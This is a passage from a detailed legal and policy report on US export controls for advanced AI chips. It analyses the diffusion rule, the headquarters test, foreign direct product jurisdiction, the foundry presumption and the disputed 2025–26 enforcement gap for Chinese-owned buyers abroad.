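BIS gave different reasons for restricting the D:5 countries and for restricting other countries. It had earlier concluded that military and intelligence services in certain destinations of concern could use "even small quantities" of advanced chips. In other countries, it was worried about clusters large enough to train the most advanced models. This explains why the low-performance exception would have let a company in Kenya buy 1,699 H200s a year but would not have let a company in China buy any.

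The explanation is less convincing for some of the other countries on the list. A university in Zimbabwe would have faced a presumption of denial for a single H200, while one in neighbouring Zambia could have used the exception. BIS first made its finding about small quantities in rules directed at China, and it offered no separate evidence about Zimbabwe. In BIS's defence, a small exception for minor D:5 countries would have given smugglers another route, and an applicant with a harmless project could still seek a licence. But a small buyer may not bother to apply, particularly when BIS has told it to expect a refusal.

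BIS began its case for requiring licenses worldwide with purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. As in 2023, it cited open-source reports of these purchases without giving names, dates or quantities. The headquarters test had covered such purchases since November 2023, so reports of earlier sales would explain why BIS adopted the test but not why it needed to go further. Reports of later sales would make a much stronger case for a worldwide requirement, because they would show that sellers were missing or ignoring the buyers' ownership.

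BIS's better argument was the risk of diversion, in which chips reach a restricted user through someone else. The headquarters test relies on the seller to find out who owns a buyer, which front companies are set up to hide. A worldwide license requirement would let officials examine suspicious sales themselves and track where the chips went. BIS thought some risk remained even with a vetted buyer in an allied country.

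The low-performance exception weakened this protection. A seller using it had to obtain a certificate from the buyer covering the quantity of chips and their onward transfer, but the buyer did not have to identify its headquarters or ultimate parent in it. The seller could send BIS a copy up to 30 days after shipping. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H200s, required advance notice, which gave officials a chance to intervene. A front company that concealed its Chinese owner could still have tried to buy up to 1,699 H200s a year without anyone in government approving the sale. BIS accepted some risk of this so that ordinary small buyers would not have to wait for a licence.

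The rule also made the two undefined terms, "headquartered" and "ultimate parent company", matter more. A seller now had to apply them to use any of the new exceptions, even for a buyer with no apparent link to China. A seller that could not tell where a parent company had its headquarters did have a safer choice than in 2023. It could apply for a licence, which it might need anyway, and give BIS the facts.

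The rule restricted rented computing only in part. Validated end users could not train a 4E091 model for a company based outside the favoured countries without BIS's permission, and buyers using the Artificial Intelligence Authorization had to make a similar promise. But validated end users could rent out machines for inference, which means running a finished model. BIS stated that it would prohibit this only if equivalent restrictions applied to computers in the United States. That position is reasonable if the danger lies in training, since a ban limited to foreign data centres would merely send customers to American ones. It fits less well with the finding that even a small number of chips could help a foreign military. The rule separately forbade validated end users from letting military and intelligence bodies from D:5 countries use the chips, but an operator would have had to recognise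 such a customer even when it used an ordinary commercial account.

### What would have happened to the three sales

If BIS had enforced the rule, the seller in case A would have needed a licence to send the 1,000 H200s to Beijing, and BIS would have reviewed the application under a presumption of denial. The same was true in 2024, except that a different paragraph required the licence.

In case B, the seller would have needed a licence because the worldwide requirement covered Malaysia. Because the subsidiary's parent was in Beijing, the new exceptions would not have applied and the application would have faced a presumption of denial. The outcome would have been the same as under the 2023 test, except that not knowing about the parent would no longer have been a defence.

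The sale in Case C would probably have gone ahead without an individual licence. The order was about 15.8 million TPP, well under the low-performance exception's annual limit of 26.9 million, and neither the Singapore company nor any parent was based in a restricted country. The seller would have had to ship directly to the buyer rather than through a distributor, obtain the certificate and notify BIS in advance. The exception did not depend on who would rent the computing power, so the Beijing customer would not have disqualified the sale unless the Singapore company was a front.

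The control on model weights would not have been much of an obstacle for that customer either. At their full theoretical speed on 16-bit numbers, 1,000 H200s would take more than three years to reach the control's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and real training runs are slower. The Beijing company could have trained smaller models in Malaysia and taken the weights home without a licence under 4E091.

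For a much larger data centre, requiring more than about 1,700 H200s a year, the Singapore company would have needed either a licence within Malaysia's quota or validated end user status. With that status, it would have had to give BIS a list of its customers, and it could have rented the machines to the Beijing company for inference but not for training a 4E091 model.

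## How US law reaches AI chips made abroad

The diffusion rule, like the headquarters test before it, could restrict only chips that were subject to the EAR. An H200 is not automatically subject to the EAR, because a factory in Taiwan makes it and Nvidia can have it shipped from there to Malaysia without it entering the United States. If the EAR covered only goods that had been in the United States, chip companies could avoid the controls by keeping their products out of the country.

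BIS controls chips made abroad through "foreign direct product" rules, which bring foreign-made goods under the EAR when they are made with specified US technology, software or equipment. The rule for AI chips, § 734.9(h), dates from October 2022. It is effective because chipmakers find American tools very hard to avoid. In the preamble to its January 2025 rule for chip factories, BIS wrote that making the most advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools, and that exceeding its performance thresholds without them is "extremely challenging" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

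A foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it meets both the product test and the destination test in section 734.9(h). Other parts of the regulations determine whether the seller then needs a licence.

### The product test

Only certain items can meet the product test. The January 2025 text, which AGORA reproduces, lists them as 3A090 chips, 4A090 computers, the technology for making either, and the chips, computers and components in the related ".z" entries. An ordinary phone processor falls outside the test, no matter how many American machines the factory used.

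The item must also have one of two links to American technology. An item has the simpler link if it is the "direct product" (immediate result) of technology or software that is subject to the EAR and appears in one of 27 control list entries. These entries cover electronics, computers, telecommunications and encryption, including software for designing chips and running chipmaking equipment. The H200 has this link because its production technology is controlled and Nvidia supplies that technology from the United States.

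An item also meets the product test if it is made in a plant outside the United States and the plant, or a "major component" of it, is itself a direct product of US-origin technology or software in those 27 entries. The EAR define a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The equipment does not have to be American. If a Japanese company builds an etching machine using listed American technology, and a Taiwanese factory needs that machine to make an AI chip for a South Korean customer, the chip meets the test.

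The test sets no minimum share of American equipment. One essential American machine has the same legal effect as many, so if a chipmaker replaced most of its American equipment, its legal position would not change until it had replaced every listed item.

### The destination test, from China to "any location worldwide"

BIS has changed the product test less than the destination test, which it has widened twice.

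| Version | Where the chips had to be going |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | China, with Macau added in January 2023 |
| October 2023 | Macau and most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 |
| January 2025 | "Any location worldwide" |

The test also covers a chip that will go into another product, such as a server, if that product is bound for a covered destination. The only exception is for products designated EAR99, meaning they are subject to the EAR but not on the control list. Without this provision, a seller could send its chips to a server factory in Taiwan and argue that Taiwan was their destination.

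The destination test applies if there is "knowledge" of where the item is going, a term the EAR define broadly. When the test listed particular countries, a South Korean company selling its own chips to a distributor in Kenya had no duties under this provision unless it knew, or was avoiding finding out, that the distributor would send them on to China. Since January 2025, the knowledge requirement has had almost no effect on finished chips, because any destination now meets the test and every seller knows that its goods are going somewhere.

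The law firm King & Spalding described the 2025 change as imposing US licensing requirements on foreign-made items bound for any location. That was a fair summary at the time, because both US jurisdiction over these items and the diffusion rule's licence requirement were worldwide. BIS has since repealed the worldwide licence requirement but kept the worldwide jurisdiction.

### Designs from Macau and D:5 companies

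The second clause of the destination test concerns chip designs. It covers technology for producing "a mask or an integrated circuit wafer or die" if the entity that developed it, or that entity's ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A mask is a patterned plate that a factory uses to print circuits with light onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. The factory then cuts the wafer into dies, which become the individual chips.

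Suppose a Beijing company designs a powerful AI chip with American software and sends the manufacturing files to a factory in Taiwan. The files are technology for producing a 3A090 chip and a direct product of the American software, so they meet the product test. In 2023 and 2024, they would not have met the country part of the destination test, because Taiwan is not in any of the listed groups. The design clause would still have made them subject to the EAR because a Beijing company had developed them. The result would be the same if the company's Singapore subsidiary had designed the chip.

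BIS has little practical power over the Beijing company. It has much more over the factory, which depends on American equipment and must not use the files if it knows they were sent in breach of the EAR. The clause therefore lets BIS intervene before any chips are made. Controls on finished chips would come too late if the factory had already made thousands and the designer had found a way to collect them.

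A note extends the clause to transactions in which a company based in Macau or a D:5 country has any role, such as purchaser, intermediate consignee or end user. The headquarters test's two undefined terms, "headquartered" and "ultimate parent company", also appear here, so a factory can have the same doubts about a design customer that a seller has about a buyer.

Read literally, the design clause has not been needed to establish jurisdiction since January 2025. Design files sent to Taiwan are now "destined to any location worldwide", so they are subject to the EAR regardless of who developed them. The clause still identifies the designs that concern BIS most.

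### A sale from South Korea to Kenya

An example with no American company shows how far the 2025 change went. A South Korean firm designs a data-centre chip with a TPP of 6,000, which puts it in category 3A090.a. A factory in Taiwan makes the chip with machines that meet the product test. The firm then sells 1,000 of the chips from a Seoul warehouse to a Kenyan bank, which has no foreign parent and will use them itself in Nairobi.

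| | Is the chip subject to the EAR under § 734.9(h)? | Does the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 version | No | No |
| October 2023 version | No | No |
| Diffusion rule as written | Yes | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Since 19 November 2026 | Yes | No |

Before 2025 this provision did not cover the sale because Kenya was not a listed destination. Under the diffusion rule the seller would have needed a US licence or an exception to send the Korean product there. The order comes to 6 million TPP, well within the annual limit of 26.9 million for small buyers, so the seller could probably have shipped after notifying BIS.

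The firm no longer needs that permission, because Kenya is not among the destinations that require a licence and the buyer has no link to a restricted country. But the chips are still subject to the EAR, so the firm cannot ignore the Entity List. If the bank later sells the chips to a Chinese company's office in Nairobi, it needs a US licence for that in-country transfer, even though the chips have never been in the United States and are not leaving Kenya.

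The same firm would still need a licence to ship to Vietnam or to a Malaysian bank, because of the destination. It would not need one for a sale to Germany unless the buyer's ownership or the planned use triggered the requirement.

The license requirement for Chinese-owned buyers applies to a Taiwanese-made chip only if § 734.9(h) or some other rule has already brought the chip under US law. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the requirement's move from § 744.23 to § 742.6.

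### The de minimis rule

Under an older rule, a foreign-made product is subject to the EAR if more than a "de minimis", or negligible, proportion of its value is controlled American content. The usual thresholds are 10 per cent for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria and 25 per cent for everywhere else, according to slides from a webinar held by the ESD Alliance (2026), a chip-design trade group.

If a Malaysian company builds an industrial computer with $3,000 of controlled American parts and sells it for $20,000, the American share is 15 per cent. A sale to Kenya would not be subject to the EAR, but a sale to Iran would be.

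The de minimis rule, which measures American content, works poorly for AI chips. A processor made in Taiwan with American etching machines and design software can have no American content, because those tools leave no parts in the chip. Section 734.9(h), a foreign direct product rule, does not depend on content. Either rule is enough to make a product subject to the EAR, so a chip below the de minimis threshold can still be covered as a foreign direct product.

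BIS has also been narrowing the de minimis rule where it would let sensitive goods through. In October 2023 it set the threshold at zero for certain lithography machines. The November 2026 control on data centres has a similar effect for American chips inside foreign-made equipment. Morrison Foerster calls it a "see-through" provision, under which resellers cannot rely on the de minimis rule if they know of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain.

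### The foundry presumption

Widening the destination test did not fix a weakness in section 734.9(h). The section covers only chips that fall under the relevant control list entry, and a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, may not know how powerful a customer's chip is. A customer that understates the chip's performance can make it appear to fall outside that entry, and therefore outside the product test.

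In a letter to BIS dated 6 August 2026, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote that the Chinese design firm Sophgo had ordered roughly $500 million worth of wafers from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, as if for its own products, and then diverted them to Huawei. Huawei had been under strict US export restrictions since 2020. In October 2024, researchers at the analysis firm TechInsights found a die made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend AI processors. The chairman wrote that Huawei obtained millions of dies through Sophgo, and he mentioned a possible $1 billion penalty for TSMC.

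BIS had already told foundries to treat any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign and investigate it, whatever the customer claimed. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the control thresholds. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product. Foundries could not always check the design themselves, because some contracts barred them from analysing confidential design files, and it is hard to determine a chip's performance from those files anyway.

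The foundry rule, published in January 2025 as 90 FR 5298, reversed the burden of proof. Since 31 January 2025, foundries and packaging firms have had to presume that a logic chip made with a 16- or 14-nanometre process, or a more advanced one, is a 3A090.a chip for data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose the manufacturing process and transistor count as its measures because companies in the supply chain can verify them without trusting the designer. A foundry knows which process it is using and can confirm the transistor count with the packaging firm.

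The presumption covers far more than AI chips, since phones, cars and network equipment also use processors made this way. While it stands, such a chip counts as a 3A090 item and so meets that part of the product test in § 734.9(h). In practice the presumption therefore brings ordinary foreign-made chips under US control until someone shows that they are harmless. The rule provides three ways of doing this:

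- The designer has a trusted status. "Approved" designers are on a list that BIS maintains after vetting them. "Authorised" designers qualify temporarily if they have their headquarters in Taiwan or a partner country in groups A:1 or A:5, have no office or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country, and agree to give the foundry information that it passes on to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip and verifies that it has fewer transistors than the limit, normally 30 billion.
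- A packaging firm on a BIS list does the packaging and verifies the count.

Authorised designer status was meant to be an interim step towards approval. Under the 2025 text, from 13 April 2026 a designer also had to have applied for approved status to qualify, and its authorisation would expire 180 days after it applied.

The presumption originally relied on the diffusion rule, which supplied the worldwide licence requirement for 3A090.a chips. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, a foundry could argue that it no longer needed a licence to deliver presumed AI chips to a customer outside China. The House Select Committee on China asked BIS to rule this out. Its chairman proposed either guidance confirming that the worldwide requirement still applied to foundries, or a new rule that would repeal the diffusion rule but re-establish the requirement for foundries.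 The chairman added that, as far as the committee knew, TSMC and other foundries had continued to comply, so the danger was future misuse.

### How the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways out

The November 2026 rule kept the presumption but made it harder for some designers to overcome. The South Korean journalist 이 (2026) reported in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that having the foundry or a listed packaging firm verify the transistor count no longer overcomes the presumption if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers need approved or authorised status.

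The test for designers is broader than the headquarters test for buyers. A buyer in Bangkok with a Thai parent company passes the headquarters test, but a designer with the same location and parent cannot use transistor verification.

A hypothetical Malaysian start-up with no foreign owner designs a 12-nanometre chip for factory cameras. The chip has 6 billion transistors, a fifth of the normal limit. Before November, a listed packaging firm could verify the count, and the foundry could deliver the chips without a US licence. Now the start-up needs approval from BIS. It cannot become an authorised designer under the 2025 criteria, because Malaysia is in neither partner group. Until BIS approves the start-up, the foundry has to treat the chip as a data-centre AI chip and needs a licence to send it to Malaysia. A French-owned start-up in Paris with the same design could still use the old routes.

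The change may affect Chinese designers of ordinary chips even more. A Shanghai company that has a Taiwanese foundry make its phone processors cannot be an authorised designer, and it can no longer rely on a transistor count. It needs either a place on the approved list or a licence, even though its chips may have nothing to do with AI.

According to 이, the change is aimed at Chinese investors who set up disguised companies in Southeast Asia, divide an AI chip into parts that each fall below the limit, and order them from foundries in South Korea or Taiwan. BIS says more broadly that the US government needs to oversee companies from certain countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. The danger is plausible because a packaging firm can count the transistors in the parts it handles without knowing what the customer will do with them later.

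There is less public evidence that anyone has exploited these routes. The Sophgo orders date from 2023 and 2024, before the presumption existed. In its letter, the committee gave no later example and asked BIS whether it had found any diversion resulting from failure to follow the foundry rule. Small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor routes, and they will bear much of the burden. Companies in South Korea, which has six of the 24 listed packaging firms, including Samsung Electronics, may too.

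### Why the worldwide scope survived

The formal repeal of the diffusion rule in November 2026 left the worldwide destination test in place. Many exporters had reason to expect the test to disappear with the rule. When BIS announced the rescission in May 2025, Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* listed the test among the changes the rule had made. Morrison Foerster considers the test's survival a major development, along with that of the licence exception for firms that develop, produce and store advanced chips.

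The most likely explanation is that the new controls would not work properly without it. None of the five countries added in November is in D:1, D:4 or D:5. If BIS had restored the destination test of October 2023, a chip going directly from Taiwan to a Malaysian-owned company in Kuala Lumpur would not have been subject to the EAR under § 734.9(h). The new licence requirement for Malaysia would not have applied to many of the chips it was meant to cover, including those in the sale from South Korea if the buyer had been Malaysian.

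The control on rented computing raises the same problem on a larger scale, because it applies to data centres "wherever located". It also applies if a data centre receives its chips lawfully and later starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS can enforce the control much more easily if the chips have been subject to the EAR since their first sale.

The November rule allows the Secretary of Commerce to add to the five countries, after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Because jurisdiction is already worldwide, a new licence requirement for an added country covers foreign-made chips at once. BIS could have written a narrower destination test that named the five countries and described the restricted buyers and data centres, but that test would need an amendment for each new country or a clause that expanded it automatically.

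Keeping the exception for manufacturers reduces some of the disruption. An AI chip may pass through several companies and countries before it reaches its user, and Malaysia has a large packaging industry.

### The sovereignty objection

In the sale from South Korea to Kenya, neither the seller nor the buyer is American, and nothing crosses the US border. Each country can regulate its own companies and the goods on its territory. The United States goes much further when it regulates a transaction because a factory in a third country used a machine based on American technology. Under worldwide jurisdiction, it claims this power over sales from every country, including allies that have their own export controls. South Korea may consider the sale safe, but Washington can change the terms by adding a country to its list.

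Governments in the region have reacted cautiously to the November rule. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim of Malaysia accepts the rule for American firms but rejects limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). Section 734.9(h) covers finished chips based on how a factory made them, regardless of the buyer's nationality, so it also affects a Malaysian investor buying South Korean chips. The licence requirement for Malaysia does distinguish by nationality, but it exempts qualifying American buyers and still applies to the investors Anwar wants to protect.

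Singapore's response was more accommodating. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang 2026) quotes a government statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to "circumvent or violate the laws of other countries". The government also said it was discussing the details of the measure with US authorities. The statement does not endorse worldwide US jurisdiction, and Singapore could refuse to help companies evade American law while still doubting how far that law should reach.

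The United States replies that the controls protect its technology and would fail if they stopped at the border. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the November rule as a way to stop companies using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. BIS has also reported persistent attempts to evade the chip controls through intermediaries and shell companies. In the US view, a foreign company that chooses to use American tools accepts the conditions that come with them.

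This reply is strong for the H200. An American company designs the chip, and the commercial choice to manufacture it abroad should not decide whether China can buy it. The reply is weaker for a South Korean chip whose only American link is one essential machine. BIS itself maintains that advanced chipmakers have no real alternative to American technology, and it is hard to say that companies have accepted a condition they cannot refuse. BIS requires no licence for most sales to countries such as Kenya or Germany, which softens the practical effect, but it has kept the power to require one.

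In the November rule, BIS also warned that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower status in the export control system. It could also add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List. A government that disputes the US legal claim must therefore weigh its objection against its access to American chips and the American market.

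## Whether the headquarters test lapsed between May 2025 and May 2026

On 31 May 2026, BIS told exporters that they still needed a licence to sell the most powerful AI chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. In BIS's view, this requirement had applied continuously since November 2023. Other officials in the administration thought such sales had been legal for the past year. The disagreement goes back to May 2025, when BIS abandoned the diffusion rule without repealing it.

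### The announcement of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, two days before sellers had to start complying with the diffusion rule, BIS announced in a press release that its head, Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler, had instructed officials not to enforce it (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS planned to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and to issue a replacement later.

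BIS objected that the rule burdened American companies and gave dozens of countries second-tier status. It did not object to the restrictions on China, and Kessler spoke of keeping the technology away from adversaries. But his instruction had no exceptions, and the release does not mention buyers headquartered in D:5 countries.

The Commerce Department did not issue a replacement in the following year. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft rule that would have required US approval for AI chip exports anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

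BIS issued three guidance documents with the release. The Wiley lawyers Nikakhtar, Scheetz and colleagues (2025), in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*, summarise them:

- Chinese companies had probably broken US export controls in developing or producing their own advanced AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910B. Using these chips could therefore violate General Prohibition 10, the part of the EAR that forbids people to deal in goods when they know of a violation connected with them.
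- A seller could need a licence if it knew that a cloud company would use its chips to train AI models for a customer headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. This applied where the seller also knew that the models would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.
- Sellers of 3A090.a chips should watch for signs of diversion, such as a buyer whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, they could not determine. BIS advised them to check a buyer's ownership for links to D:5 countries and to look harder at data centres of 10 megawatts or more.

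BIS's advice on diversion covered the chips at issue and told sellers to check whether a buyer had a Chinese parent, which would be odd if they were free to sell to such buyers. But a Chinese parent is a sign that chips may end up in China or with a military user, and that risk alone would justify the advice. A warning sign obliges a seller to ask questions, but it does not create a licence requirement.

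### The argument that the test lapsed

The diffusion rule had moved 3A090.a chips out of § 744.23, so only the worldwide requirement in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) covered an order for H200s from a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. A server maker could conclude that BIS had promised not to enforce that requirement.

Suppose a town bans lorries from one street. It later replaces the ban with a permit requirement for lorries on every street, then announces that it will not enforce the requirement. A driver could reasonably conclude that the first street is now open, but the town could reply that it had objected only to extending the ban to other streets.

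"The floodgates have quietly opened", an anonymous paper dated 29 May 2026, argued that there was a gap and concluded that the United States effectively had no restrictions left on Chinese companies' access to the most advanced chips. That was an exaggeration, because the supposed gap did not extend to sales in China itself. People outside the administration produced the paper, and it spread rapidly through the government, according to the Bloomberg reporter Hawkins in *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*.

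The paper also alleged, without offering evidence, that BIS had told a company in a written advisory opinion in spring 2026 that it needed no licence to sell to Chinese customers in most countries. A BIS official told Hawkins that the allegation was false but, when asked whether BIS had confirmed the gap in any other written communication, said BIS was reviewing its records.

Better support comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO reviewed the May 2025 announcement at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), dated 12 May, it decided that the non-enforcement policy was a "rule" that the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. It described the policy as a blanket suspension of the diffusion rule's licensing requirements for everyone subject to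 that rule. Less than three weeks before the guidance, then, GAO had read the announcement as covering all parties, though it was not deciding what Chinese subsidiaries could buy.

The same decision also weakens the argument for a gap. GAO found that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect until BIS completed a formal repeal, and the Commerce Department had told GAO that the rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations. The worldwide licence requirement therefore remained law, even if BIS no longer intended to enforce it.

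### The argument that it continued

BIS's defence is that it suspended only what the diffusion rule had added. The complaint in the press release was about "new requirements", which lends this some support because the restriction on Chinese-owned buyers was already more than a year old. But Kessler's instruction was about the whole rule.

Direct sales to China provide a stronger argument. The diffusion rule had moved the licence requirement for sending 3A090.a chips to China into the same worldwide paragraph. If BIS had stopped enforcing all of that paragraph, anyone could have shipped H200s to Beijing. Hawkins reports that it was widely understood that BIS would keep enforcing the controls on the 45 countries, including China, that had been subject to them since 2023. People in the trade therefore already accepted that part of the paragraph survived because it was older than the diffusion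 rule. BIS applies the same reasoning to the headquarters test.

The older restrictions on China and other destinations had been in § 742.6 before, but the headquarters test came from a different section. A seller would have had to work out that BIS was still enforcing a general requirement against one class of buyer that the worldwide paragraph does not name.

In January 2026, when BIS relaxed its review of some sales to China, it wrote that it was maintaining a presumption of denial for companies headquartered in D:5 countries but operating elsewhere. That policy would have little purpose if nobody had to apply for a license. A week later, Gibson Dunn's client alert *The Trump Administration’s New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026) said that BIS continued to apply the presumption to Chinese-owned companies abroad.

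This is good evidence of what BIS intended, though it does not settle the matter. Chinese subsidiaries in Vietnam or Saudi Arabia still needed licences because of the destination, so the policy would have had some use even if subsidiaries in Malaysia could buy freely. But BIS did not limit its statement to countries like Vietnam and Saudi Arabia. A careful seller who read it would have asked BIS before shipping to Malaysia.

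Some sellers behaved as though the test still applied. Hawkins reports that firms sought licences to ship advanced Nvidia chips to the Chinese internet company Alibaba in Malaysia. BIS (2026) also cited the worldwide paragraph in an April 2026 notice, but only while describing the foundry rule, so the citation adds little evidence that the test still applied.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

BIS began its guidance by confirming that the headquarters test still applied. It wrote that the licence requirement for 3A090.a chips covered "all destinations outside the United States", though certain licence exceptions remained available.

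BIS cited § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A) as the legal basis. It reasoned that the requirement predated the diffusion rule, so the non-enforcement policy covered sales under that paragraph only if the buyer had no headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country.

The restriction predates the diffusion rule, but BIS was relying on the worldwide paragraph, which the diffusion rule had created, while maintaining that it did not enforce that rule. It probably had little choice, because the worldwide paragraph was the only current text that required a licence for this sale. BIS had deleted the relevant chips from § 744.23, so it could hardly accuse a seller of breaking that section.

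The guidance could still be legally correct, because the paragraph remained law and an agency can enforce part of a regulation without enforcing the rest. BIS's account of the past is weaker, because BIS did not publicly explain in May 2025 that it was dividing the paragraph this way, and the guidance cites no earlier statement that did.

The requirement in the guidance is also not quite the same as the 2023 one, because the worldwide paragraph lacks the "knowledge" condition of § 744.23. This makes it harder to describe the guidance as simply continuing the 2023 requirement.

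In the November 2026 rule repealing the diffusion rule, BIS wrote that the diffusion rule "has never been enforced", but also that a licence was required "at present" for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. For an H200 going to Malaysia, that requirement came from the diffusion rule. The two statements are compatible only if BIS meant that it had never enforced the obligations the diffusion rule added.

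The guidance also dealt with chips already in use. BIS wrote that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" whose activities otherwise complied with the EAR to stop using, storing, disposing of or servicing these chips. BIS did not define "bona fide" or confirm that the original sales had been lawful. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, objects to the concession. Its *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) urges the department to start revoking Chinese firms' access to chips they obtained unlawfully.

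Most of the lawyers who commented treated the guidance as a clarification. Crowell & Moring said it closed an ambiguity created by the retreat from the diffusion rule, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2026) said BIS was affirming the 2023 requirement. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* said that the requirement had remained fully in force and that companies might have broken it inadvertently because of industry-wide confusion. Lawyers advising exporters have good reason to recommend the cautious reading, and their agreement on what BIS requires now does not establish that the position was clear before.

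China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting the global semiconductor supply chain, according to Liu (2026), in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* The lawyers and industry insiders Liu consulted expected a more limited effect because the restriction was not new. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, praised BIS for closing a loophole. Democratic senators Warren and Andy Kim criticised the delay and wanted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify, according to BTW Media's *Commerce closes AI chip overseas subsidiary loophole*.

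### What is known about purchases

Nobody has published a reliable count of the chips that Chinese-owned companies bought abroad without a licence during the disputed period. On the day of the guidance, Freifeld and Potkin of Reuters quoted one anonymous source in the chip industry who estimated "hundreds of thousands". Even 200,000 chips would equal 200 sales the size of case B. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought Chinese companies had very likely been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, "at scale", but he gave no figures. Hawkins wrote a few days later that it was unclear whether any such sales had happened.

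Trade figures do not settle whether the test lapsed. Tom's Hardware suggests that the gap could help explain a 366 per cent increase in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. FDD likewise points to a surge in orders from South-East Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries operate. But these figures include other buyers, and FDD notes that the region was having a data-centre boom. FDD also writes that Commerce had partly suspended the controls and that American firms appear to have sold the chips "illicitly", but if the controls were suspended, the sales may not have been illicit.

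Nvidia denied that its business partners had used the gap, and its spokesperson told Hawkins that they had always operated as though it did not exist. The company has an interest in saying so, but it had a separate reason not to make the sales itself. An Nvidia official told Freifeld and Potkin that the Commerce Department had imposed a licence requirement on the company by letter. AMD, its main American rival, was also under separate controls on sales to Chinese customers anywhere. The gap would mainly have helped the companies that build Nvidia and AMD chips into servers, which is how customers usually buy them.

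### How long a gap could have lasted

The length depends on which events opened and closed the gap.

| Possible start | Possible end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025, when the diffusion rule took effect | 31 May 2026, the guidance | About 16½ months |
| 13 May 2025, when BIS announced non-enforcement | 31 May 2026 | About 12½ months |
| 15 May 2025, when sellers would have had to comply with the diffusion rule | 31 May 2026 | About 12½ months |
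| 15 May 2025 | 15 January 2026, when BIS wrote that it was maintaining the presumption of denial | 8 months |

In BIS's view, there was no gap in the headquarters test. If there was one, the most defensible start date is 15 May 2025, because the old test probably still bound sellers until then. An end date in January 2026 assumes that a statement about reviewing applications gave sellers enough notice that they had to apply.

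Some press accounts give a figure of 18 months, which none of these dates produces. In June 2026, Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) counted nearly 18 months from the decision of May 2025, which was less than 13 months earlier. Eighteen months before the guidance was the end of November 2024, before the diffusion rule existed. The figure fits the time from the announcement to the formal repeal in November 2026, but the article appeared long before the repeal.

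### What past sellers risk

The BIS official who spoke to Hawkins maintained that anyone who had shipped chips to Chinese firms without a licence, even before the guidance, had violated US export controls. The law firm Pillsbury, writing after the GAO decision but before the guidance, noted that the limitation period is five years. A sale on 1 June 2025 could therefore lead to a penalty until mid-2030.

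Tech Times says sellers' exposure goes back to November 2023, when the test began. That is correct for sales that violated the original test, and those from late 2023 are still within the five-year limitations period. But a company that made such a sale in 2024 cannot argue that it relied on an announcement BIS had not yet made.

Sellers from the disputed period can make that argument, and Pillsbury thought it at least arguable that companies had relied on the press release. The argument seems strongest for a sale in the summer of 2025, when sellers had Kessler's unqualified instruction and no public correction. It is weaker for sales after the January 2026 rule. A seller that applied for a licence for one Chinese subsidiary but shipped to another without applying would also struggle to explain the difference.

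The GAO decision also creates a problem for sellers. An agency has to submit a rule to Congress before it can take effect, and BIS had not submitted the non-enforcement policy. Pillsbury concluded that no legally valid action had excused companies from the diffusion rule. On that view, even a sale to a Malaysian bank needed a licence or an exception. BIS was unlikely to pursue such a sale, since it had said it would not enforce the requirement for ordinary buyers.

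Under General Prohibition 10, if a sale was a violation, others who know about it may also break the law by financing, transporting or reselling the chips. The concession for data centres covers use, storage, disposal and servicing, all of which appear in the prohibition, but does not mention selling, lending or financing. An operator can therefore keep its servers running, but it has no similar assurance about selling them to another company.

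BIS ended the guidance by referring to the procedure for voluntary self-disclosure, under which a company reports its own possible violations. Greenberg Traurig took this as a possible sign of closer enforcement and advised companies to review past sales. A company that thinks its sales were lawful faces a difficult choice about whether to disclose them, because a disclosure would give BIS the facts it needs to bring a case.

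### Case B during the disputed period

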